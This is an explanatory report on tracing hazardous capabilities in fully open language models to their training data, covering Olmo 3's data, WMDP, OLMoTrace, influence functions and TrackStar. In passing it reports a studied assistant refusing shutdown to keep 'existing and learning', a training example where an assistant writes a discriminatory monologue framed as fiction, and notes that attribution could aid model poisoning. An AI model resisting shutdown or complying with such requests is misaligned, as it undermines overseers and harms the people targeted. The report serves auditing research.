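# Whether open pretraining data lets auditors trace hazardous capabilities to their sources

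## What a fully open model gives an auditor

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developers trained it on. Companies seldom publish that text. A few research groups do, along with the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A model released this way is called fully open. An outsider may want to know why a model can answer questions about handling dangerous viruses, or why it helps with requests it should refuse. Tests of the finished model can show that it does these things, but only the training data offers a chance of finding out where these behaviors came from.

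This kind of search, which researchers call data attribution, estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a given behaviour. How far an auditor can take it depends first on what the developer has published for each stage of training.

### The training stages

Pretraining, which takes most of the computation, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across trillions of tokens of general text. Mid-training continues this on a much smaller, selected mix, usually heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that the model is rewarded for solving.

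On 20 November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, announced Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the data for each stage of training in *Olmo 3*, and they released checkpoints from every stage.

| Stage | Data | Tokens in training | Also released |
|---|---|---|---|
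| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | up to 5.9 trillion | source pool of 9 trillion tokens; sample of 150 billion |
| Mid-training | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion | source pool of 2 trillion; sample of 10 billion |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | source pool of 640 billion |
| Post-training | Dolci | – | example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning prompts |

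The pool holds everything the developers collected and cleaned, and the mix is what they trained the model on. They repeated some documents in the mix because they judged them to be of higher quality. An auditor who searches the pool can therefore find a text the model never saw, and a document in the mix may have passed through training several times. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) removed the repeats and counted about 1.26 billion unique documents in the roughly 6 trillion tokens of Dolma 3 Mix.

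The training stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for later training. An assistant-like habit in Olmo 3 may therefore have started before post-training, and an auditor who looks only at the Dolci examples could miss its origin.

Published checkpoints help an auditor find when a model gained a capability. If the model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes at the next, the data in between is worth examining, if the auditor can identify it. *SwaFlow* (2026) publishes the data order and 386 saved training states for a suite of experimental language models trained on Dolma 3 Mix, so anyone can regenerate the text used at any training step.

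An auditor with the full release would still have to pay to train the model again. Ettinger and colleagues put training the 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Few auditors can afford one such run, let alone several with different documents removed.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

An auditor of a closed model can only query it through an interface and read what the company chooses to write about it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect its internal calculations, train it further and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the parameters would alter an output. But the developer usually withholds the training data, which leaves the auditor with no documents to attribute the output to. Matlin and colleagues call models without available training data unsuitable for document-level attribution,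 however open the weights are. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an account of their study, explains that attribution estimates hold only if the researcher can confirm that the model trained on the documents in question.

*What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 items of pretraining documentation, such as how the developer acquired the data and how much computation the training took. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and the 14 open-source releases averaged 16.07. Most open-weight developers gave the size of the corpus (23 of 27), but none gave enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the data, and none released the training code. Part of the gap in scores follows from the definitions, since access to data and code helped decide which group a model went into. The omissions in the open-source group matter more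 to an auditor. None of the 14 releases met the criterion for reporting the corpus by language, and none fully documented the overlap between training data and test questions, so an auditor with access to the text would still lack a full description of it.

Several other open releases recur in this research:

- Pythia, from 2023, is a suite of small models with a shared recipe and many checkpoints. It is still widely used, but Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* puts its largest member at around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
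- Comma is a model trained on the Common Pile, a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text.
- DCLM, short for DataComp-LM, is a testbed in which researchers compare ways of selecting training text from a common pool.
- OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, came out at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters with its full training data and thousands of checkpoints, as the OLMo Team's *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) sets out.

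### The newest models, and how far behind they are

An auditor cannot trace a capability the model does not have. Attribution methods also work poorly when a model scores little better than chance on a test, so an open model's capabilities limit what an auditor can learn from it.

The newest release, Olmicro (30 November 2026), consists of five models between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 checkpoints. The models are deliberately small. Ai2 says that pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one eight-chip machine, so a university laboratory could feasibly retrain it with some of the data removed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes larger Swiss models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, published in October. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from September, covers a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage.

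Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is far bigger, at 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA (2026) describes the family as having open weights, training data and recipes. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives Olmo 3 and the first Apertus models full marks for access to pretraining data, but it gives a related Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, two points out of three. That grade means the developer shared substantial data but not all of it. If an auditor searches the shared data and can't find the source of a capability, that proves little, because the source may be in the data Nvidia didn't release.

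The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. In hacking and related skills, the lag was six to seven months by October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Fully open models lag by at least this much, since they are all open-weight too, but how much further behind they are is less clear. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail their open-weight peers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* when he left Ai2 that the models were obviously far from the frontier in performance, even among models of similar size.

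The shortfall varies by subject, though. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2 on a mathematics benchmark against 95.4 for Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 57.5 against 67.3. The weakness in science matters for audits of biological or chemical hazards, which involve closely related knowledge. The supply of fully open models also depends on few people, and GeekWire reported that the core of the Olmo team had moved to Microsoft.

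### Hazardous knowledge and hazardous behaviour

Hazardous knowledge is information that would help somebody build a weapon or carry out an attack. Hazardous behaviour is a harmful action by the model, such as complying with a dangerous request. A model can have either without the other. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain the answers, which a user can extract by getting around the refusal. Another may comply with every request but have no useful information to offer. An auditor would naturally look for the source of hazardous knowledge in the pretraining data, but would usually start with post-training when tracing hazardous behaviour, subject to the blurring described above.

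A public exam on making weapons would itself be a guide to making them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests proxy knowledge, which correlates with hazardous knowledge but is safe enough to publish. The questions in WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material. For instance, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, and the trigger mechanism of a cyberweapon is one of its components. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information.

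Every question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The first version had 4,157 questions. Later work uses 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score is weaker evidence that a model could help, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also say that a low-skilled person could find some of the biology through routine online sources. An auditor who traces a WMDP score should therefore expect to find ordinary virology papers and security tutorials, and hardly ever a weapons manual. This limits the method, but it also keeps the research publishable. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a map from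 abilities to their sources could just as well help someone poison a model or concentrate harmful skills in it.

### Which documents support an answer, and which caused it

Suppose a model outputs the claim that a certain solvent dissolves a certain plastic, and a search of its training data finds a forum post with nearly the same wording. The post supports the answer but may have played no part in producing it. The model could have learned the fact from forty textbook pages that phrase it differently, in which case it would have given the same answer without the post.

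Matlin and colleagues, in their paper on steering pretraining, call the search for supporting documents corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution, following an earlier paper by Worledge and others. A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. Studies that trace facts have found influential documents that never state the fact in question but may have taught the model what sort of answer usually follows that sort of question. Corroborative attribution is enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a dangerous passage was in the corpus, but finding out whether deleting it would have made the model safer requires contributive attribution.

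"Cause" is still too loose, because there are several ways to change the data, and each has its own effect. Let f be a model's score on some test and θ the parameters that training produced. Then:

- Removal means training again without document z. The effect is f(θ without z) − f(θ), averaged over the randomness of training.
- Reweighting means letting z count 1 + ε times instead of once. The effect is the slope of f as ε moves away from zero.
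- Replacement means training on a different mixture. The effect is f(θ from the new mix) − f(θ from the old mix).

In an invented example, a corpus holds two laboratory manuals that teach the same technique. The model's score on questions about the technique depends only on the manuals' combined weight, w, and equals 85 − 60 × 4⁻ʷ percent. With neither manual, w is 0 and the model scores 25 percent by guessing. With both, w is 2 and it scores 81.25 percent.

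Deleting one manual lowers the score to 70, a loss of 11.25 points. The slope at w = 2 is only about 5.2 points per unit of weight, so an auditor who used it to estimate the effect of deletion would predict less than half the real loss. Replacing both manuals with an encyclopedia entry that teaches half as much as one of them (w = 0.5) lowers the score to 55. Deleting both without a replacement lowers it to 25, a loss of 56.25 points. This is far more than twice the loss from deleting one, because either manual alone was enough to teach most of the technique.

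Real corpora are full of near-duplicates, so Matlin and colleagues insist that an estimate for one kind of change to the data does not support a claim about another, and that adding up the scores of single documents does not give the effect of the group. Influence functions, the gradient-based estimates used in much of this research, approximate the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Unlearning, which trains a finished model further to make it lose what it learned from chosen data, also differs from removal because the suppressed behaviour can return when someone trains the model on unrelated facts.

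### Five kinds of claim

The same paper sorts attribution claims into five kinds. Matlin and colleagues intended the scheme for developers who want to choose better training data, but it suits an auditor just as well. The table shortens their questions to one-word names.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution: these data contributed | Attribution estimates for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would matter in later training |
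| Explanation: this property of the data may be why | Inspection of content, wording and structure, with rival explanations considered | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Prediction: the pattern holds for unseen cases | Forecasts checked against evidence that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would change the behaviour, if the forecast was only of attribution scores |
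| Intervention: changing the data changes the behaviour | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, or the result carries over to other models |
| Mechanism: the data shape the model's computation in this way | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to use next time |

An auditor does not have to work through these in order. An intervention can work even when the explanation for it is unknown or wrong.

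Matlin and colleagues apply the scheme to one earlier study, in which Coalson and others (2025) tried to find which training text made a small Pythia model toxic. They ranked documents by estimated influence, which is a contribution claim, and then tested that claim by deleting documents. Removing the top 10 percent of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Removing half of the documents cut it by 33 percent, but also made the model 21 percent worse at predicting ordinary text.

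Scoring whole documents caused the trouble, because common function words and odd tokens in harmless text raised a document's score along with passages that were in fact toxic. When Coalson and others instead scored short runs of tokens and penalised about 2 percent of all tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion parameters, and fluency stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that the intervention works, and tests of the model's internal layers gave limited support for a mechanism. But the larger models were trained on the same subset of text with the same tokens marked, so the results don't show whether the property they found would identify harmful passages in a corpus they had not examined.

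## OLMoTrace and the search for exact matches in training text

The simplest way to use published training text is to search it. If a model writes a dangerous passage, an auditor can search the data for the same words without retraining the model or computing gradients. Ai2 runs a public tool for this called OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It finds the stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

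For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Nearly all of that is pretraining text. Mid-training adds 34 billion tokens and post-training adds 1.6 billion.

### The sorted index

Reading trillions of tokens from start to finish for every query would take far too long. OLMoTrace relies on a search engine that sorts the text in advance, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) present in *Infini-gram*. Its index is a suffix array: a list of every position in the text, arranged in the alphabetical order of whatever follows from that position. For the five-word text "the cat saw the dog", the list looks like this:

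| Place in the list | Starting word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2nd | cat saw the dog |
| 2 | 5th | dog |
| 3 | 3rd | saw the dog |
| 4 | 1st | the cat saw the dog |
| 5 | 4th | the dog |

The index is sorted, so entries that begin with the same word or phrase, such as "the", sit side by side. To count a phrase, the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. An index of OLMo 2's size needs about 40 halvings.

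The list can also be used to find the longest match for a phrase that never occurs in full. "The cow" would belong between the fourth and fifth entries. An entry that shares the longest opening with it must be next to that spot, so checking the two neighbours is enough to find the longest match, which is "the". OLMoTrace uses this method to find the longest match from any point in a response with a single lookup, instead of trying one length after another.

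Infini-gram sorts token numbers rather than letters and needs 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the order. The indexed OLMo 2 data therefore takes up about 32 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built an index of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one 128-processor machine, and counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. A modest laboratory could run such an index because it stays on disk and searching it requires no GPUs.

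### From a response to its documents

One example in the OLMoTrace paper starts from an OLMo model's harmless claim that the "space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair."

OLMoTrace first finds the longest match in the training data from each starting position in the response. It drops any match that sits inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or line, or cuts a word in half. The whole Space Needle clause remains as one span, so the auditor now knows that this exact string was in the training data at least once.

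A typical response yields far more spans than anyone wants to read, and most are stock phrases. OLMoTrace keeps the rarest, scoring each span by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

P(span) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₙ)

Suppose, with invented frequencies, that "one" makes up 1 in 400 words, "of" 1 in 50 and "the" 1 in 25. "One of the" then scores 1 in 500,000. If "space" makes up 1 in 5,000 words and "needle" 1 in 200,000, "space needle" scores 1 in a billion and ranks ahead, though it is shorter. The tool keeps a number of spans equal to 5 percent of the tokens in the response, so it keeps 23 for a response of 458 tokens. The Space Needle clause passes easily because it is long and contains uncommon words. The auditor can be fairly sure that the match is more than a common turn of phrase.

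Next, the tool fetches up to ten passages for each span, choosing at random if there are more. It returned ten for the Space Needle clause, which is the limit, so the auditor can't tell from the display whether the clause occurs exactly ten times or far more often. The auditor would have to query infini-gram for the count.

The tool then merges overlapping spans and combines passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query combines the user's prompt and the model's response, so a page about Seattle landmarks should rank above one that mentions the tower in passing.

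The auditor can then open a document and, for most pretraining documents, find the address of the original web page. That page may be unreliable. The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace* reports a demonstration in which one of the documents for a question about the Space Needle was a personal blog.

In this example, the model also wrote "space needle" in lower case and "World Fair" instead of "World's Fair". A page with the usual spelling cannot match the full clause, even if it clearly states the fact. The model may well have learned the date from such pages, in which case the ten documents displayed would be the ones that happened to share its odd spelling.

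### How often the documents are relevant

Liu and colleagues timed OLMoTrace on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use. Responses averaged 458 tokens, and the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the spans and fetch the passages.

A human expert also scored the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attack symptoms would get 0, a page on cancer in general 1, a page on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a page on a breast cancer symptom 3. The first document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43.

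Those scores were for an early version. The team then switched to GPT-4o as the judge. Its scores for the same results were slightly lower (1.73 and 1.28) but mostly agreed with the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The team used GPT-4o's scores to tune the settings. For instance, ranking spans by rarity instead of length raised the share of first documents scoring at least 2 from 57.1 to 64.3 percent. The final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five, and 63.3 percent of first documents scored 2 or 3.

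More than a third of the top-ranked documents were on the wrong subject, too broad or too vague. The final figures may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o both guided the tuning and graded the result. The scores also measure relevance to the topic, not influence on the model.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, describes asking Olmo 3 Think 32B for his own conference biography. The model wrongly said that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about a different person, and none of the documents it highlighted were related to him. An auditor checking a false but alarming claim about a pathogen could easily get a similar result. It might mean that the model made the claim up, that the source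 used other words, or that the matching span fell outside the 5 percent that the tool keeps.

### Searching for hazardous text

Exact matching works best when a model repeats its training text verbatim. If the model reproduces two sentences of a laboratory protocol or a block of attack code, OLMoTrace can find the original in seconds, giving the auditor solid evidence that the text was in the corpus. That may be enough for a developer deciding what to filter next time.

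An auditor can also query the corpus directly. Infini-gram's public interface, documented in *API Endpoint*, counts phrases, returns the documents that contain them, and accepts combinations such as one technical term near another (within 100 tokens by default). This is a quick way to check whether a corpus discusses a hazardous technique at all. But when a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines only a random sample of them. A zero count for two common terms therefore doesn't prove that the corpus is clean. According to the documentation, a search for "birds" and "oil" can return zero because of this sampling.

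Even light rewording can stop OLMoTrace from finding a text's source. Since relevance scores can't show whether a tool finds the true source, researchers also run tests where they know the source in advance. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes one such test on code whose variable and function names had been changed. It used mean reciprocal rank, which gives a full score when the true source ranks first, half when it ranks second, and so on. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points out of 100 below a rival method. It beat the rival on 7-token snippets, because they seldom contain a changed name. In longer snippets, every changed name breaks the match, and the short fragments that remain occur in many unrelated files. This is a serious weakness for tracing hacking skills, because renaming variables is one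 of the easiest edits to make.

Models also make small changes of this kind when they recite prose. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, report that counting near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones reveals significantly more memorised text. OLMoTrace may still catch the unchanged pieces of a near-copy, but it will find few or no matches for a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

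Knowledge pieced together from several documents is harder still to trace. In another example from the OLMoTrace paper, a model solves a competition problem in combinatorics, and the tool finds one line of the calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The match shows the auditor where the model had seen this arithmetic, but not how it came to use it for this problem. An auditor would face the same difficulty if a model combined a fact from a virology paper with a method from a textbook, and the danger would come from the combination.

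OLMoTrace cannot trace WMDP scores to training documents, because a model answering multiple-choice questions produces no wording of its own to match. An auditor could ask the model to explain its answer and trace the explanation, but the documents that share the explanation's phrasing may not be the ones from which the model learned the answer. Searching the corpus for the questions themselves is more useful, since it would show whether the test had leaked into the training data.

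This problem also affects hazardous behaviour, because a model can learn to comply with bad requests from examples on different subjects. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on cheaper gradient-based attribution, includes a small audit of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The audit looked for training examples that two gradient-based methods each ranked as the most influential for many queries, but that a text-similarity search did not return. In one, a post-training example, the user asks for a discriminatory monologue framed as fiction, and the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes it. The similarity search missed this example even though, unlike exact matching, it did not require shared wording. The influence rankings are estimates, so the example is a promising lead but not yet an established cause.

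### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues write that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that nobody should treat them as supporting evidence or citations either. A match therefore doesn't establish even corroborative attribution until someone has read the document, because the matching words may appear in a passage that denies the claim. The paper does rely on the heuristic that training examples with overlapping wording are likely to be influential. That is a reasonable guess about where to look first, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it, and some influential documents never state the fact in question, which is a reason to doubt it.

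The infini-gram paper shows how easily matches arise by chance. Liu and colleagues compared human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing corpus documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. At the median position in the test text, the preceding six tokens still appeared word for word in the corpus. The writers hadn't learned these phrases from the corpus. A few words in a row are likely to turn up somewhere in that much text, and OLMo 2's data is nearly 13 times larger.

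A sensible auditor would run a control, for example by tracing a human-written passage on the same subject, published after the training data was collected. If that passage produces about as many matches of about the same length, the matches in the model's response mean very little. But a verbatim run of sixty tokens with a single source would be good evidence of memorisation.

### Newer models, and use in audits

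OLMoTrace first supported the 32-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMoE, a smaller related model. Ai2 connected it to Olmo 3 in November 2025 through its Playground, the website where Willison tried the tool. Ai2's announcement of Olmicro a year later does not mention OLMoTrace.

The indexes that infini-gram lists for direct searches include the full OLMo 2 data, DCLM's baseline corpus and the Pile (the corpus behind Pythia), but not Dolma 3. An auditor who wants to count phrases in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would have to build an index, which at 7 bytes per token would fill about 41 terabytes and take a little over a week on a machine like the one described above. Infini-gram mini, a newer engine, needs less space. According to the sizes in its *API Endpoint*, its index of the DCLM corpus takes 7.5 terabytes, while the original design would need about 30. Infini-gram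 mini also covers recent crawls of the open web, though finding a passage there does not show that any particular model trained on it.

Ai2 promoted OLMoTrace partly as a tool for oversight. Sophie Lebrecht, its chief operating officer, told The AI Economy that it could help industries that need traceability to satisfy regulators. Jiacheng Liu, who led the work, was more modest in the same article, saying, "We're just showing you some associations".

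No published audit of a hazardous capability seems to have relied on OLMoTrace. Das, Jain and Chadha (2025) come closest in *TRACEALIGN*. They match unsafe outputs to training text and call the matches root causes, an interpretation that OLMoTrace's developers warn against. When Matlin and Chakraborty traced social reasoning in Olmo 3, they used influence functions to investigate which documents had shaped the model's answers. Ai2 listed five of its open resources that they had used, and OLMoTrace was not among them.

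## TrackStar and estimates of which documents influenced an answer

An influence function estimates how the probability of a model's answer would change if a training document were given slightly more or less weight in training. It can therefore trace a correct choice on a multiple-choice test, which OLMoTrace cannot do. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and researchers applied it to neural networks in 2017. TrackStar, a method from Google DeepMind, makes it practical to run over a whole pretraining corpus.

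### The influence function

Training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training documents as small as possible. The loss L(z, θ) of a document z is low when the model predicts its tokens well. With N documents, training minimises

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

At its minimum, J has no slope in any direction. If one document, z, gets a little extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead, and the minimum moves. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate where it moves.

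The calculation begins with the gradient of the training document's loss, ∇L(z, θ). The gradient has one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The extra weight on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, because that lowers the loss.

How far the parameters move depends on the other documents. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. The extra weight barely shifts a parameter where the loss curves steeply, because even a small move would make the model much worse on the rest of the corpus, but it shifts the parameter a long way where the curve is shallow. At the new minimum the slopes must cancel again, which for a small ε means that H × (change in θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0. The change in θ is therefore −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.

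The last ingredient is the query. Let f(θ) be the log-probability of the answer under investigation. Its gradient, ∇f(θ), gives the rate at which f rises with each parameter. Multiplying this list by the parameter changes, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the effect on the answer per unit of extra weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Adding one more copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting it to ε = −1/N. The predicted change in f is the influence multiplied by ε.

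An invented model has two parameters and was trained on 1,000 documents. H has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the average loss curves eight times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The query's gradient is (1, 1).

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the document's loss | (−4, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Parameter change per unit of weight | (0.5, 0) | (0, 2) |
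| Influence on the answer | 0.5 | 2 |
| Predicted change in f from one more copy | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Influence if the Hessian is left out | 4 | 2 |

A looks twice as influential as B without the Hessian, but B is four times as influential as A once the Hessian is included, because A affects only a parameter that the rest of the corpus tightly constrains.

The assumptions behind this derivation do not hold for real language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many sets of parameters would fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the estimate more narrowly, as how the finished model would shift if it put more weight on z while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. They warn that influence functions have matched actual retraining poorly in neural networks, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations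 inside a model during training. An auditor who wants to know what deleting a document would have done still has to retrain the model without it.

### Influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoided building H by treating each layer as independent and describing each layer's curvature with much smaller matrices. In their tests, this approximation, known as EK-FAC, did about as well as the usual iterative method and was far faster. It let them study models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

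Computing the training gradients then took the most compute. Doing so for every sequence in the corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for every query. Grosse and colleagues first used keyword scores to pick 10,000 candidate sequences per query, but found that this biased the results because it missed cases where the model had generalised from text that shared few words with the query. For most of their analysis, they instead compressed the query gradients until many fitted in memory at once, and compared each training gradient with all of them. This let them scan at least 10 million sequences, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

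In one query, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant declined because it wanted to go on "existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about subjects like Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, talks to the crew shortly before they leave it. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. An auditor searching the corpus for text about AI systems resisting shutdown would probably have found the novel but had no reason to look at the desert scene.

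Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many sequences. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. In the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached an influence of 1 for any of the eight queries they plotted. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Famous quotations were an exception. When the model recited the Gettysburg Address, the 100 most influential sequences all contained nearly the same passage, so the method does detect memorisation.

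Two documents that give a reader the same information can get very different influence scores if they present it in a different order. For the claim that the first president of the United States was George Washington, sequences had a strong influence only if they mentioned the office before the name. With the order reversed, the influence fell almost to zero.

### What TrackStar adds

Grosse and colleagues had to recompute the training gradients for each new batch of questions. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which computes each document's gradient once, shrinks it and saves it for later queries. Chang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

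TrackStar turns every document and every query into a vector G:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P [∇L(z, θ) / √V]

It then scores a document z against a query q by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

score(z, q) = G(z) · G(q) / (‖G(z)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

Dividing by √V is the optimizer correction. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters during training, keeps a running estimate V of each parameter's typical squared gradient. A few parameters have very large gradients on almost any text, and dividing by √V stops them from dominating the comparison.

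P is a random projection. It reduces the billions of numbers in the gradient to 65,536 new ones, each a sum of the original numbers multiplied by random weights. This loses detail, but two gradients that pointed in similar directions before the projection usually still do afterwards.

TrackStar uses R in place of the Hessian. It estimates R from how the projected gradients vary together, and applies half of the correction to the document and half to the query. Part of R comes from the training documents and part from the queries. Chang and colleagues included the queries because their questions all followed set templates, and without this step the top results tended to resemble the template instead of being relevant to the particular fact.

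The unit normalization divides by the lengths ‖G(z)‖ and ‖G(q)‖. Long documents tend to have large gradients, which can push them up the ranking for every question. In the two-parameter example, a document with ten times A's gradient would have an influence of 5 and rank above B. With H in place of R, and without the optimizer correction or the projection, the cosine is 0.33 for A and 0.94 for B, however large their gradients are. In a search of the whole corpus, leaving out both R and the normalization made TrackStar return mostly long, irrelevant passages. After normalization, the score no longer estimates a change in log-probability, so an auditor can use it to rank documents but not to predict how much the model would lose if somebody deleted them.

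Storing the vectors is a serious expense. At 4 bytes per number, 65,536 numbers take 262,144 bytes. Matlin and Chakraborty's count of 1.26 billion unique documents in Dolma 3 Mix therefore implies

1.26 billion × 262,144 bytes ≈ 330 terabytes

The 330 terabytes is about eight times the size of an infini-gram index for the same mix. The same calculation for the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues indexed gives 96 terabytes, or 87 in binary units, which agrees with the size they report. Cutting each vector to 4,096 numbers would reduce the 330 terabytes to about 21. But for their largest model, results were still improving at 65,536 numbers, and they stopped there only because they ran out of memory.

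An auditor with a fixed list of questions can avoid most of this storage. The TrackStar pipeline in Bergson, an open-source attribution library, stores the query gradients and scores the training documents against them, according to Bergson's *Trackstar* documentation. However, a new list of questions requires computing the training gradients again. Researchers have since applied TrackStar to Dolma 3.

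### Tracing facts through C4

Chang and colleagues trained three models, with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. They trained each model on all 160 billion tokens twice. Because they were investigating models they had trained themselves, they knew exactly which text had been used.

The queries were 5,415 facts with fixed wording, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". For each fact, Chang and colleagues ranked all 365 million passages with TrackStar and with two ordinary search methods that don't use the language model. One was BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to order its results. The other was Gecko, which compares passages by overall meaning.

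They judged the top ten passages in two ways. First, a separate model checked whether each passage stated the fact. In a hand-checked sample, 13 percent of the passages it accepted did not state the fact, and 11 percent of those it rejected did. Second, they trained the finished language model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

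| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25, a keyword search method, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had an average effect on the model's answer about two and a half times as large.

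A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on a model as judge. TrackStar chose from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in a dataset that marks which ones state each fact. One training step on a marked sentence raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percent on average, while a step on one of TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 percent. The marks are automatic and contain some errors, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

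The training-step test somewhat favours TrackStar, because both use gradients of the finished model. The test also measures what a passage would add to the finished model, which may differ from what it contributed when the model first trained on it. Chang and colleagues chose this test because repeatedly retraining the 8-billion-parameter model with different passages removed would have taken too much compute.

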